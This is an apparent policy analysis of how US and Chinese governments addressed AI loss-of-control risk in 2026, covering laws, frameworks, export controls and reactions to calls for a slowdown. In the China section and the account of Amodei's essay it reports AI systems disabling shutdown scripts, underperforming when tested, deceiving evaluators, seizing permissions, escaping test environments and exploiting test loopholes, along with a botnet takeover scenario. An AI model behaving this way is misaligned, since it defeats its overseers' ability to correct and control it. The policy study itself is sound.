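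On the same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order requires nothing of developers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the word in the accord's title also refers to AI in general. The official term now covers even a chatbot on a government website, which may make it harder to write a law about superintelligence in the usual sense.

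### What Congress has proposed

No federal law requires a frontier developer to test a model for loss of control, though several bills would. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that developers of advanced AI take part in a federal evaluation program before deployment or pay $1 million a day. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a draft called the Great American AI Act when OpenAI, itself a frontier developer, proposed federal rules in a blueprint of its own. Khan (2026) examines that blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

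By early December 2026 there were three main federal proposals to regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest bill. It would let a regulator stop a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would not know in advance what they had to achieve. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills belong on the third step, though approval before release would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

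The SAFE AI Act goes further, though it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and respond directly to loss of control by making developers liable if their models harmed others through actions nobody intended. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is the fourth step. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic estimates that other developers will have matched its Mythos model by then.

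Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is the clearest proposal in American politics for a unilateral slowdown. The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

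None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

### What Washington does to China

Washington has been much more willing to use binding rules against its rival. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, without a license. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips within the limits, and a year later officials lowered the limits. These controls are on the fourth step of the scale because no Chinese laboratory can escape them by passing a test.

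In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have required licenses to export chips to much of the world and to export the most advanced proprietary models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. A year later, officials revived the idea of treating a model as a controlled export, this time for two Anthropic models.

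The chip controls have shifted repeatedly despite the talk of a race. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25% for the government, and the next month the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026.

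Supporters of the sales, including Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that China will otherwise build its own chips and stop depending on American ones. That may be true in the long run, but the H200 sales would have let Chinese developers train stronger models sooner. A government terrified of Chinese domination, or of a Chinese system running out of control, would not have wanted to sell them. Money and trade diplomacy seem to have weakened Washington's restraints on Chinese AI developers as well as on its own.

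Still, Washington treats computing power very differently at home and abroad. It limits China's access to chips, while Trump has ordered faster federal permits for data centers in the United States.

The table places each measure on the four-step scale and shows whether it would have a point without misuse.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Step | A point without misuse? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
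| Biden's order, 2023 | Developers of very large models | 2 | Yes, in part | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No developer | 1, with some voluntary testing | Slightly | Administration policy |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | States | None; it removes restraint | No | In force |
| Order of June 2, 2026, and testing framework | Developers that volunteer | 2 | Not by design; tests for hacking ability | In force; framework finalized in August |
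| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 3 | Not on the stated reason | Models back on sale |
| Accord of September 29, 2026 | Six companies, morally | 2 | Yes, in part | Signed |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 2 | Yes, in part | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 2 | Yes, in part | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | 3 | Depends on the tests | Not law |
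| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | 3 | Depends on the tests | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | 3, with power to go to 4 | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All American developers | 4 | Yes | Not law |
| Controls on AI chips | Chinese buyers, through American sellers | 4 | Yes, but fear of dominance explains them | Tightened November 2026 |

The mandatory federal measures address hacking or China, while those that address loss of control are voluntary, defunct or still before Congress. The state laws are the only ones that impose legal duties concerning loss of control, and they require only disclosure.

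### Is voluntary cooperation enough?

The administration begins its case with the AI race. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and presents their removal as the start of a new era of innovation. Trump's order against state laws rests on the related argument that companies should not have to comply with fifty different sets of rules. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the September summit the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

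A better argument for cooperation than dislike of regulation is that AI changes faster than agencies write rules. A requirement that seems sensible when officials draft it may be useless when it takes effect, whereas an informal request works at once. The government got early access to models from OpenAI and Google within weeks of the June 2026 order, while its policy on dangerous viruses took more than fourteen months. The companies also understand their models far better than officials do, and they have good commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. Huang told the summit that "safety is how trust is earned", and Sacks said afterwards that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

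Much of this is persuasive as a reason to talk to the companies, but less so as a reason not to impose legal requirements on them as well. The government can make the basic duty compulsory and keep the details flexible, as Biden did when he required companies to report their test results without prescribing most of the tests.

Commercial incentives are also less reliable than the administration suggests. Basu recounts that on the day of the summit, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started to break into other organizations' systems. Those executives had good reason to avoid a scandal, but they also had competitors. In the models of racing teams described earlier, each team skimps on safety if it expects the others to. A promise does little to change that, since a company that keeps it can still lose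 business to one that doesn't.

If a law bound every American frontier developer equally, none would fall behind another by obeying it. They might all lose some ground to China, which is the administration's real objection, but how much would depend on what the law required. A pause in training might use up months of a lead that Wildeford and Delaney put at only about six months in 2025. Outside audits and monitoring during training would slow developers much less, and the six signatories have already agreed to them.

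At least one of those signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wanted more and told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu calls him the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. A mandatory version would have required Anthropic to do only what Amodei had just promised, and would have held its competitors to the same commitments.

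## What has China required of its own AI developers?

China already has a regulator that can keep an AI model from the public until it passes a test, while Congress has only proposed one. But the test mostly covers political and other forbidden content. Chinese officials and experts have written about loss of control in growing detail since 2024, but almost always in documents that do not legally bind developers.

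### How loss of control entered official texts

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024, having written it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Much of it deals with familiar problems such as biased output and leaked data. But according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters also thought that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this first version as closer to a "declaration" of goals and principles than a working tool.

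In September 2025, TC260 added a scenario to the framework in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gather resources and seek power, so people might get little warning. The committee also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to a later expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control in this version, alongside the Communist Party's usual concern with controlling information.

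The third version, dated September 14, 2026, changed the most. Earlier versions treated loss of control as something that might happen one day. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a warning that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, as models begin to optimize and improve themselves. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape their foresight and control.

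The framework also lists several kinds of disobedience among the flaws of current models, including taking system permissions without authorization, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, though the framework names no company. In two years the framework had moved from speculation about self-aware machines to descriptions of failures that engineers could test for.

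But the same document makes innovation the first priority. It favors regulatory "sandboxes", controlled trials in which officials tolerate mistakes. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. This is partly reasonable, since a hospital or power grid that relies on AI needs a dependable supplier. Still, the document warns of self-accelerating AI while also objecting that other countries could deny China the hardware it needs to develop AI faster.

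None of the three frameworks is law. In a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter described version 3.0 as guidance without mandatory force. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, replied that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. That gives developers some reason to follow it, because the CAC also approves their products.

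An expert interviewed in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's national radio network (央广网), said that in practice companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical center, admitted in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing of safety guardrails. A company could therefore follow the framework in good faith and never face an outside test of whether its model can be shut down. The frameworks amount to statements of concern and voluntary testing, so even the third version reaches only the second step of the scale.

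### What developers must do before release

The binding rules are older and address fears other than losing control of AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures from the CAC and six other agencies. Companies must complete a security assessment and register with the CAC if their service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a category that covers practically every major chatbot. Officials test the model themselves before allowing a service to launch, and they can later order corrections or suspend the service. By 2025 they had approved several hundred services.

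This is the third step, binding approval. The only comparable US measure is the export controls that briefly took two Anthropic models off the market.

A technical standard describes what a model must do to pass. It lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The rest cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. A 2024 version of the standard also urged caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but these abilities are not among the 31 risks that models are tested for.

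Most of these rules address dangers other than a model acting against its makers' wishes. Stopping a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre may not make it any easier to switch off. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video, which helps people recognize fakes but does nothing to keep a model under control.

The interim measures also apply only to services offered to the public. A laboratory that releases nothing does not have to register, however powerful its models are. Officials added the exemption for research, among other concessions, after companies and academics commented on a stricter draft from April 2023. China's approval system therefore does not cover internal use, and neither would the MONITOR Act in the United States.

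Still, China's review system makes the lack of a test for loss of control harder to excuse. Chinese officials already examine each model before release and could add questions about shutdown, deception and self-replication by revising the standard, whereas American officials would need a new law to require such tests of every developer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a similar problem. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on these models, and that nobody can repair every copy afterwards. Yet Chinese developers release many of their strongest models this way, with official approval. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presents the open release of Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as evidence of national strength. Open models have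 good arguments in their favor, since they spread the technology widely and let outsiders inspect it. But a government whose first concern was loss of control would at least want to test a model's behavior thoroughly before its developer gave up the ability to recall it.

### New guidelines for agents, but no AI law

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that come closer to addressing loss of control than any other Chinese measure for developers. According to the Straits Times article, developers must get better at detecting improper behavior by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside tampering with data and algorithms, and say users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

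These duties would make sense even if nobody misused an agent. The user's right to the final say is one of the few official measures in either country that deals with gradual, passive loss of control. The right may be hard to maintain, because someone who asks an agent to carry out 500 small tasks won't want to approve each one, and approving them all unread leaves the user with very little control.

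The guidelines are hard to enforce because, under China's law on administrative penalties, only laws, regulations and formal departmental rules can create fines. Officials therefore have to rely on other legislation. If an agent leaked personal data or damaged a network, they could punish its developer under the privacy or cybersecurity laws, but they would have more trouble punishing a company whose agent had ignored an instruction without harming anyone. The guidelines also don't stop a developer with poor safeguards from building a more capable agent. They belong on the second step, though regulators could move them to the third by making the controls a condition of registration.

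China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds an article on AI, but the article mainly requires the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to improve ethics rules and risk monitoring. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation, which is an early stage of lawmaking.

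### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article

China's top leader has meanwhile spoken about the danger himself. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". He also wanted to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation given by MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such signals.)

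The wording about human control had already appeared in a set of national ethics norms in 2021 and in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in 2023. But a speech by Xi carries unusual weight in the Chinese system. In this one he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later TC260 included the same four items, in nearly the same words, under the framework's principle on preventing loss of control. A Chinese leader's general remarks can become rules in this way, but by December 2026 these had led only to more guidance.

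Party publications have also printed arguments for developing AI more slowly. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily (2026), that current methods of training AI to follow human values would probably fail with superintelligence. Zeng preferred a slightly slower pace to taking risks with humanity's future. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), summed up this view in its full headline as "Better slow than sorry". In the original, however, the interviewer complained that "some developed countries" had the accelerator pressed to the floor. The interviewer thus directed the criticism of reckless development abroad, though Zeng's argument applied equally to China.

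In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some Chinese readers take the journal's term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", but the article describes the danger to human survival explicitly. The tone had changed since July, when the journal ran a commentary under the pen name Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* (roughly, "let technology always remain a human tool").

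Analysts disagree about how significant the *Qiushi* article is. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may see it as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy. These readings are compatible. *Qiushi*'s editors are unlikely to print a warning about human extinction that the leadership finds embarrassing, so the article probably shows that the subject is now respectable within the Party. But like Xi's speech, it is a statement of concern, which is the first step. It did not call for a slowdown, and no new duty on developers is known to have followed by early December.

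### The drive for speed

The government's economic plans are much more specific. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI Plus initiative, which aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education, public services and most other parts of life. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials' careers depend partly on meeting such targets, and they have no comparable targets for keeping agents under control.

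AI Plus is central to the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In its proposals for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. It also asked for better AI laws and ethics rules, but less urgently. On November 26, 2026, less than two weeks after the *Qiushi* warning, People's Daily celebrated an AI-driven economy taking shape "at an accelerating speed" in *The intelligent economy* (2026).

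To escape dependence on American chips, Beijing set up a third state investment fund for the semiconductor industry in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It has also sometimes discouraged companies from buying foreign chips. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the CAC told large technology firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Such an order can slow a laboratory that has no equally good domestic chip, so China has in a small way held back its own project. But the aim, which had nothing to do with fear of AI, was to build a domestic industry that would later let Chinese laboratories go faster.

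AI Plus is mainly about using AI, not about reaching superintelligence first. To anyone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence, it is therefore less alarming than a crash program, though putting agents into most workplaces within a few years increases the passive kind of risk. The focus on use is also less reassuring than it once was, because some Chinese laboratories now openly pursue the kind of AI that worries TC260.

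A Chinese laboratory needs no permission to attempt recursive self-improvement internally, even though TC260 names self-accelerating AI in the opening pages of its framework. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along in this work than many in the West realize, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the columnist Thorbecke (2026) cites Qian's point as a sign that neither country can see much of the other's risks.

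The table sets out the Chinese measures, again asking whether each would have a point if no person ever misused AI.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Step | A point without misuse? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Providers of public services | 3 | Slightly; mostly about content | In force |
| Technical standard for generative AI | The same providers, through registration | 3 in practice | Slightly | In force |
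| Labels on AI-generated content, 2025 | Services and platforms | 2 | Hardly | In force |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | No one | 1, with some voluntary testing | Yes, in part | Replaced by version 3.0 |
| Safety framework 3.0, 2026 | No one; regulators may use it as a yardstick | 2 | Yes, in part | Current guidance |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Mainly the state | 1 | Slightly | In force |
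| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Agent developers, without fines of their own | 2 | Yes, in part | Issued |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | No one | 1 | Yes | Echoed in version 3.0 |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | No one | 1 | Yes | No known change in rules |
| General AI law | Developers, if passed | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Under study |
| AI Plus, five-year plan and chip funding | No developer | None; they encourage speed | No | In force |

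### Why warn so much and require so little?

The simplest explanation of the binding rules is that the Party fears disorder more than runaway machines. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six major AI risks. The first was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translated in Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Chen was referring to hostile people using AI to spread rumors and stir up conflict. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. This ranking fits the rules well, since a company must pass a test on political content, but a test on deception is voluntary.

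Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race cannot be separated from the need to preserve the Party's control. If so, the two fears may overlap more than the ranking suggests. A leadership that tolerates no independent churches or trade unions has an obvious reason to dislike a superintelligence outside its control. That concern could eventually produce strict rules on loss of control, but for now it mainly leads officials to check what models will write about politics, because uncontrolled political speech is the loss of control they have experience with.

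Confidence that AI can be controlled explains more of what China has not required. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. China has acted roughly as a government with this belief would, writing a new framework every year, encouraging experiments in sandboxes, and expecting to deal with problems as they appear. In a longer transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen, the legal scholar interviewed on state television, recommends a "dynamic balance" in which officials tighten safety requirements as the risk rises and relax them as it falls.

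Gradual adjustment has worked fairly well for chatbots, because officials can see an embarrassing answer, order a correction and check the result. It is poorly suited to recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory may have no visible failures until its systems are improving too fast for anyone to correct them. In 2025 TC260 itself described a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap, which was a reason not to rely on gradual adjustment.

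China's shortage of chips may also make the danger feel distant. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he conceded the need for balance. Speeding up to feel the risks is an odd way to learn about a danger that could be irreversible. Chinese developers can study American accidents without repeating them, as TC260 did, and they already have some of their own. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a test environment in the summer of 2026, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-signed a company paper warning that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy".

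Being behind gives China a reason not to slow down alone. In the small model described earlier, the trailing state has a 30% chance of finishing first and a 30% risk of losing control if it does. If slowing down halved its chance of finishing first and cut that risk to 5%, it would score about 0.35, against 0.38 for racing, so it should race. Slowing down would reduce the chance that somebody loses control only from 23% to about 18%, because the leader would probably finish first anyway.

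DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu expects AI to overtake human experts in writing low-level code, Liu's own specialty. But Liu says that if one researcher deliberately held up training, other companies' models "would develop all the same" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu also doesn't trust Anthropic and OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, so fear of a rival's dominance is another reason to continue. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing a similar argument from Americans, that the United States can't slow down because China won't.

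However, a shortage of chips cannot explain why Beijing has skipped precautions that would cause little delay. Adding a shutdown test to the existing registration process would delay a release by days or weeks and would hardly change which country reached superintelligence first. A state that fears uncontrollable AI should want that test just as much when it is behind as when it is ahead.

Some of the warnings may be meant for foreigners. Chinese diplomats raised the subject early. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", according to an earlier edition of MIRI's collection of statements. TC260 publishes its frameworks in English as well as Chinese, and Thorbecke thinks the third was clearly aimed at Western audiences. *Qiushi* published its warning days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Talk of human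 control lets China present itself as a responsible power and ask for a bigger part in writing global rules. The shared technology and end to export controls that it demands would also help it catch up.

But diplomacy explains the tone of these texts better than it explains their technical content. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would not need to tell its developers how models disable shutdown scripts, or to issue guidelines in May on blocking and recovering from an agent's mistakes. *Qiushi* is also written chiefly for Party officials, who are an unlikely audience for a campaign aimed only at foreigners, particularly one about the danger of a technology they have been ordered to promote.

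The concern therefore seems real, at least among the experts and regulators who write the frameworks, but it has not yet overridden the leadership's economic plans. When the heads of several American laboratories called for slower development in September 2026, Chinese officials and state media dismissed their warnings as fearmongering in the same week that TC260 published its own.

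## How did both governments answer the call for a slowdown in September 2026?

Officials usually talk about losing control of AI when nobody is asking them to act on it, but in September 2026 they faced calls to act. Within five days, a researcher at a leading American laboratory and then the heads of three such laboratories said publicly that AI was advancing too recklessly or too fast, and both governments had to respond.

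### From a resignation to a plan

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. The first post had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that their senior staff expressed more fear in private than in the press. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

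On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that OpenAI's agents escaped. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast. Both reasons would still hold if no one misused AI, so the essay is about loss of control in the strict sense.

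Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

Later in the essay, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and asks Washington to keep advanced chips and the equipment for making them out of China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wants officials to stop smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

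The table separates the requests and places them on the four-step scale of restraint.

| Asked of | Request | Step |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies in the United States and other democracies | Give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access | 2 |
| The same companies, together | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress | 4, if the limits bind |
| The US government, about its own companies | Require the access; give companies the legal support they need to coordinate | 2, and help with 4 |
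| The US government, about China | Withhold chips and equipment; stop smuggling, remote access and distillation | 4, on the rival |
| China | Accept similar limits, if others can verify them | 4, on both |

Anthropic committed only to the first request, for outside evaluators. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He also says some kinds of coordination would need the government's help, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

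Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. That is a fair criticism of what Anthropic promised, but less so of what Amodei proposed, since he also asked governments to make other companies do the same. He went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation. They include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

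Two competitors endorsed the first essay within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote only, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Neither reply committed anyone to a date or a limit. Still, the endorsements removed a common excuse for inaction, that the industry would fight any restraint.

### Washington's answer

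President Trump answered the next day, during a golf tournament at his resort in Ireland. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, he said "we can put guardrails" but named none. He blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". He also said winning would help deal with the risks.

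In the small model described earlier, a government with a large lead should slow down unless it thinks its own AI is fairly safe. Trump claimed the lead and refused to slow down, but he also dismissed the danger, so his position is at least consistent. His claim that winning would reduce the risks is harder to reconcile with that position. If he meant that a safe American system would protect everyone from later ones, American engineers would first have to keep control of it, and Amodei doubted they could do that at the current speed.

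Officials could have made a better argument from the opposite premise, that the American lead is too small to risk. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. A country that is barely ahead loses much more by slowing down alone than one with a large lead. But that is an argument for seeking limits on both sides, and it is awkward for a president to make while boasting about his lead.

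House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to acknowledging the danger. On September 13 he said that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", and he proposed a meeting with the heads of the industry. Two days later, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi, he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. But nobody in the exchange had asked for a moratorium, and one of Amodei's main points was that companies could not do this by themselves. Johnson did not answer Amodei's actual request.

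Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Such accountability is compatible with racing, because a company can keep up its pace and pay for the damage afterwards. It might make developers more careful about accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

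The opposition was friendlier to the idea. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House, wanted "decisive action now" to slow the pace of development, as the chief executives had suggested. But neither Jeffries nor Johnson said what Congress should do, and Jeffries complained that Republican leaders were letting members go home for the rest of September. Trump also kept supporting new data centers, although politicians in both parties were backing away from them. Their retreat gave him political cover to slow permits, which would have been a simple way to slow the whole industry.

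The big meeting took place and produced the voluntary accord of September 29. Officials adopted the part of the plan that leaves the companies in charge.

### Beijing's answer

Chinese reactions came from sources with very different authority. The only clear reply from a ministry was short and came on September 14. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, and called on all parties to promote its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

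Guo may have been objecting to fear of China rather than denying that AI is dangerous. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, later described the question as being about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo didn't call loss of control imaginary, and a Chinese standards committee published its own warning about it the same day. Semafor summed up the weekend with the headline *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). That is probably a fair guess at the government's attitude, though Guo's reported words contain no explicit refusal to slow down.

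Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry also attacked the essay, calling it proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. But ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), another Associated Press story, connects the ministry's complaints to a different dispute. A few days before the essay, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, and the ministry had called the accusation groundless.

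The strongest language came from a newspaper, the Global Times, rather than a ministry. Its editorial of September 13 called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) also reports a less noticed passage, in which the editorial argued that shutting China out of global innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development. So even the editorial treated the danger as real, and used it as an argument against export controls. The argument has some merit, since laboratories that share nothing will repeat each other's mistakes, but the editorial weakened it by not offering to share anything.

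Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published his essay on AI risks the same weekend. He can hardly have written it as a reply to Amodei, but it shows what worried a senior official. Martin reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, without alleging that anyone had used them against China. Chen was describing a rival's dangerous tools, and he feared whoever held them.

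Chen did ask for restraint at home. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster progress on laws that would cover research and development as well as use. Such laws could cover the laboratories' internal work, which China's current rules exempt. According to the same article, he also wanted more research into chips and condemned "technological barriers" abroad. Chen's essay therefore resembles Amodei's, since both men want stricter supervision at home and regard the other country's progress as a threat.

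### Did the demand for chip controls spoil the request?

Amodei wanted to keep chips from China long before he wanted a slowdown. In January 2026 he compared selling China advanced chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He was openly asking for the controls before he raised the new fear, which counts against the theory that he invented a safety scare to get them. It also means that the controls did not follow from that fear. His essay proposed two policies, each for a different danger.

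There is a good case for combining the slowdown with the controls. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China kept going, and the controls are his answer. He believes they would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, and the United States could then give up some of that lead to work on safety.

The small model supports this reasoning. With its assumed risks, slowing down is better than racing if it reduces a state's chance of finishing first by less than about a fifth. Without controls, slowing down reduced that chance from 70% to 40%, a drop of more than two fifths. If chip controls hold the rival back enough to bring the drop below a fifth, a frightened government would do better to slow down than to race, even without a treaty.

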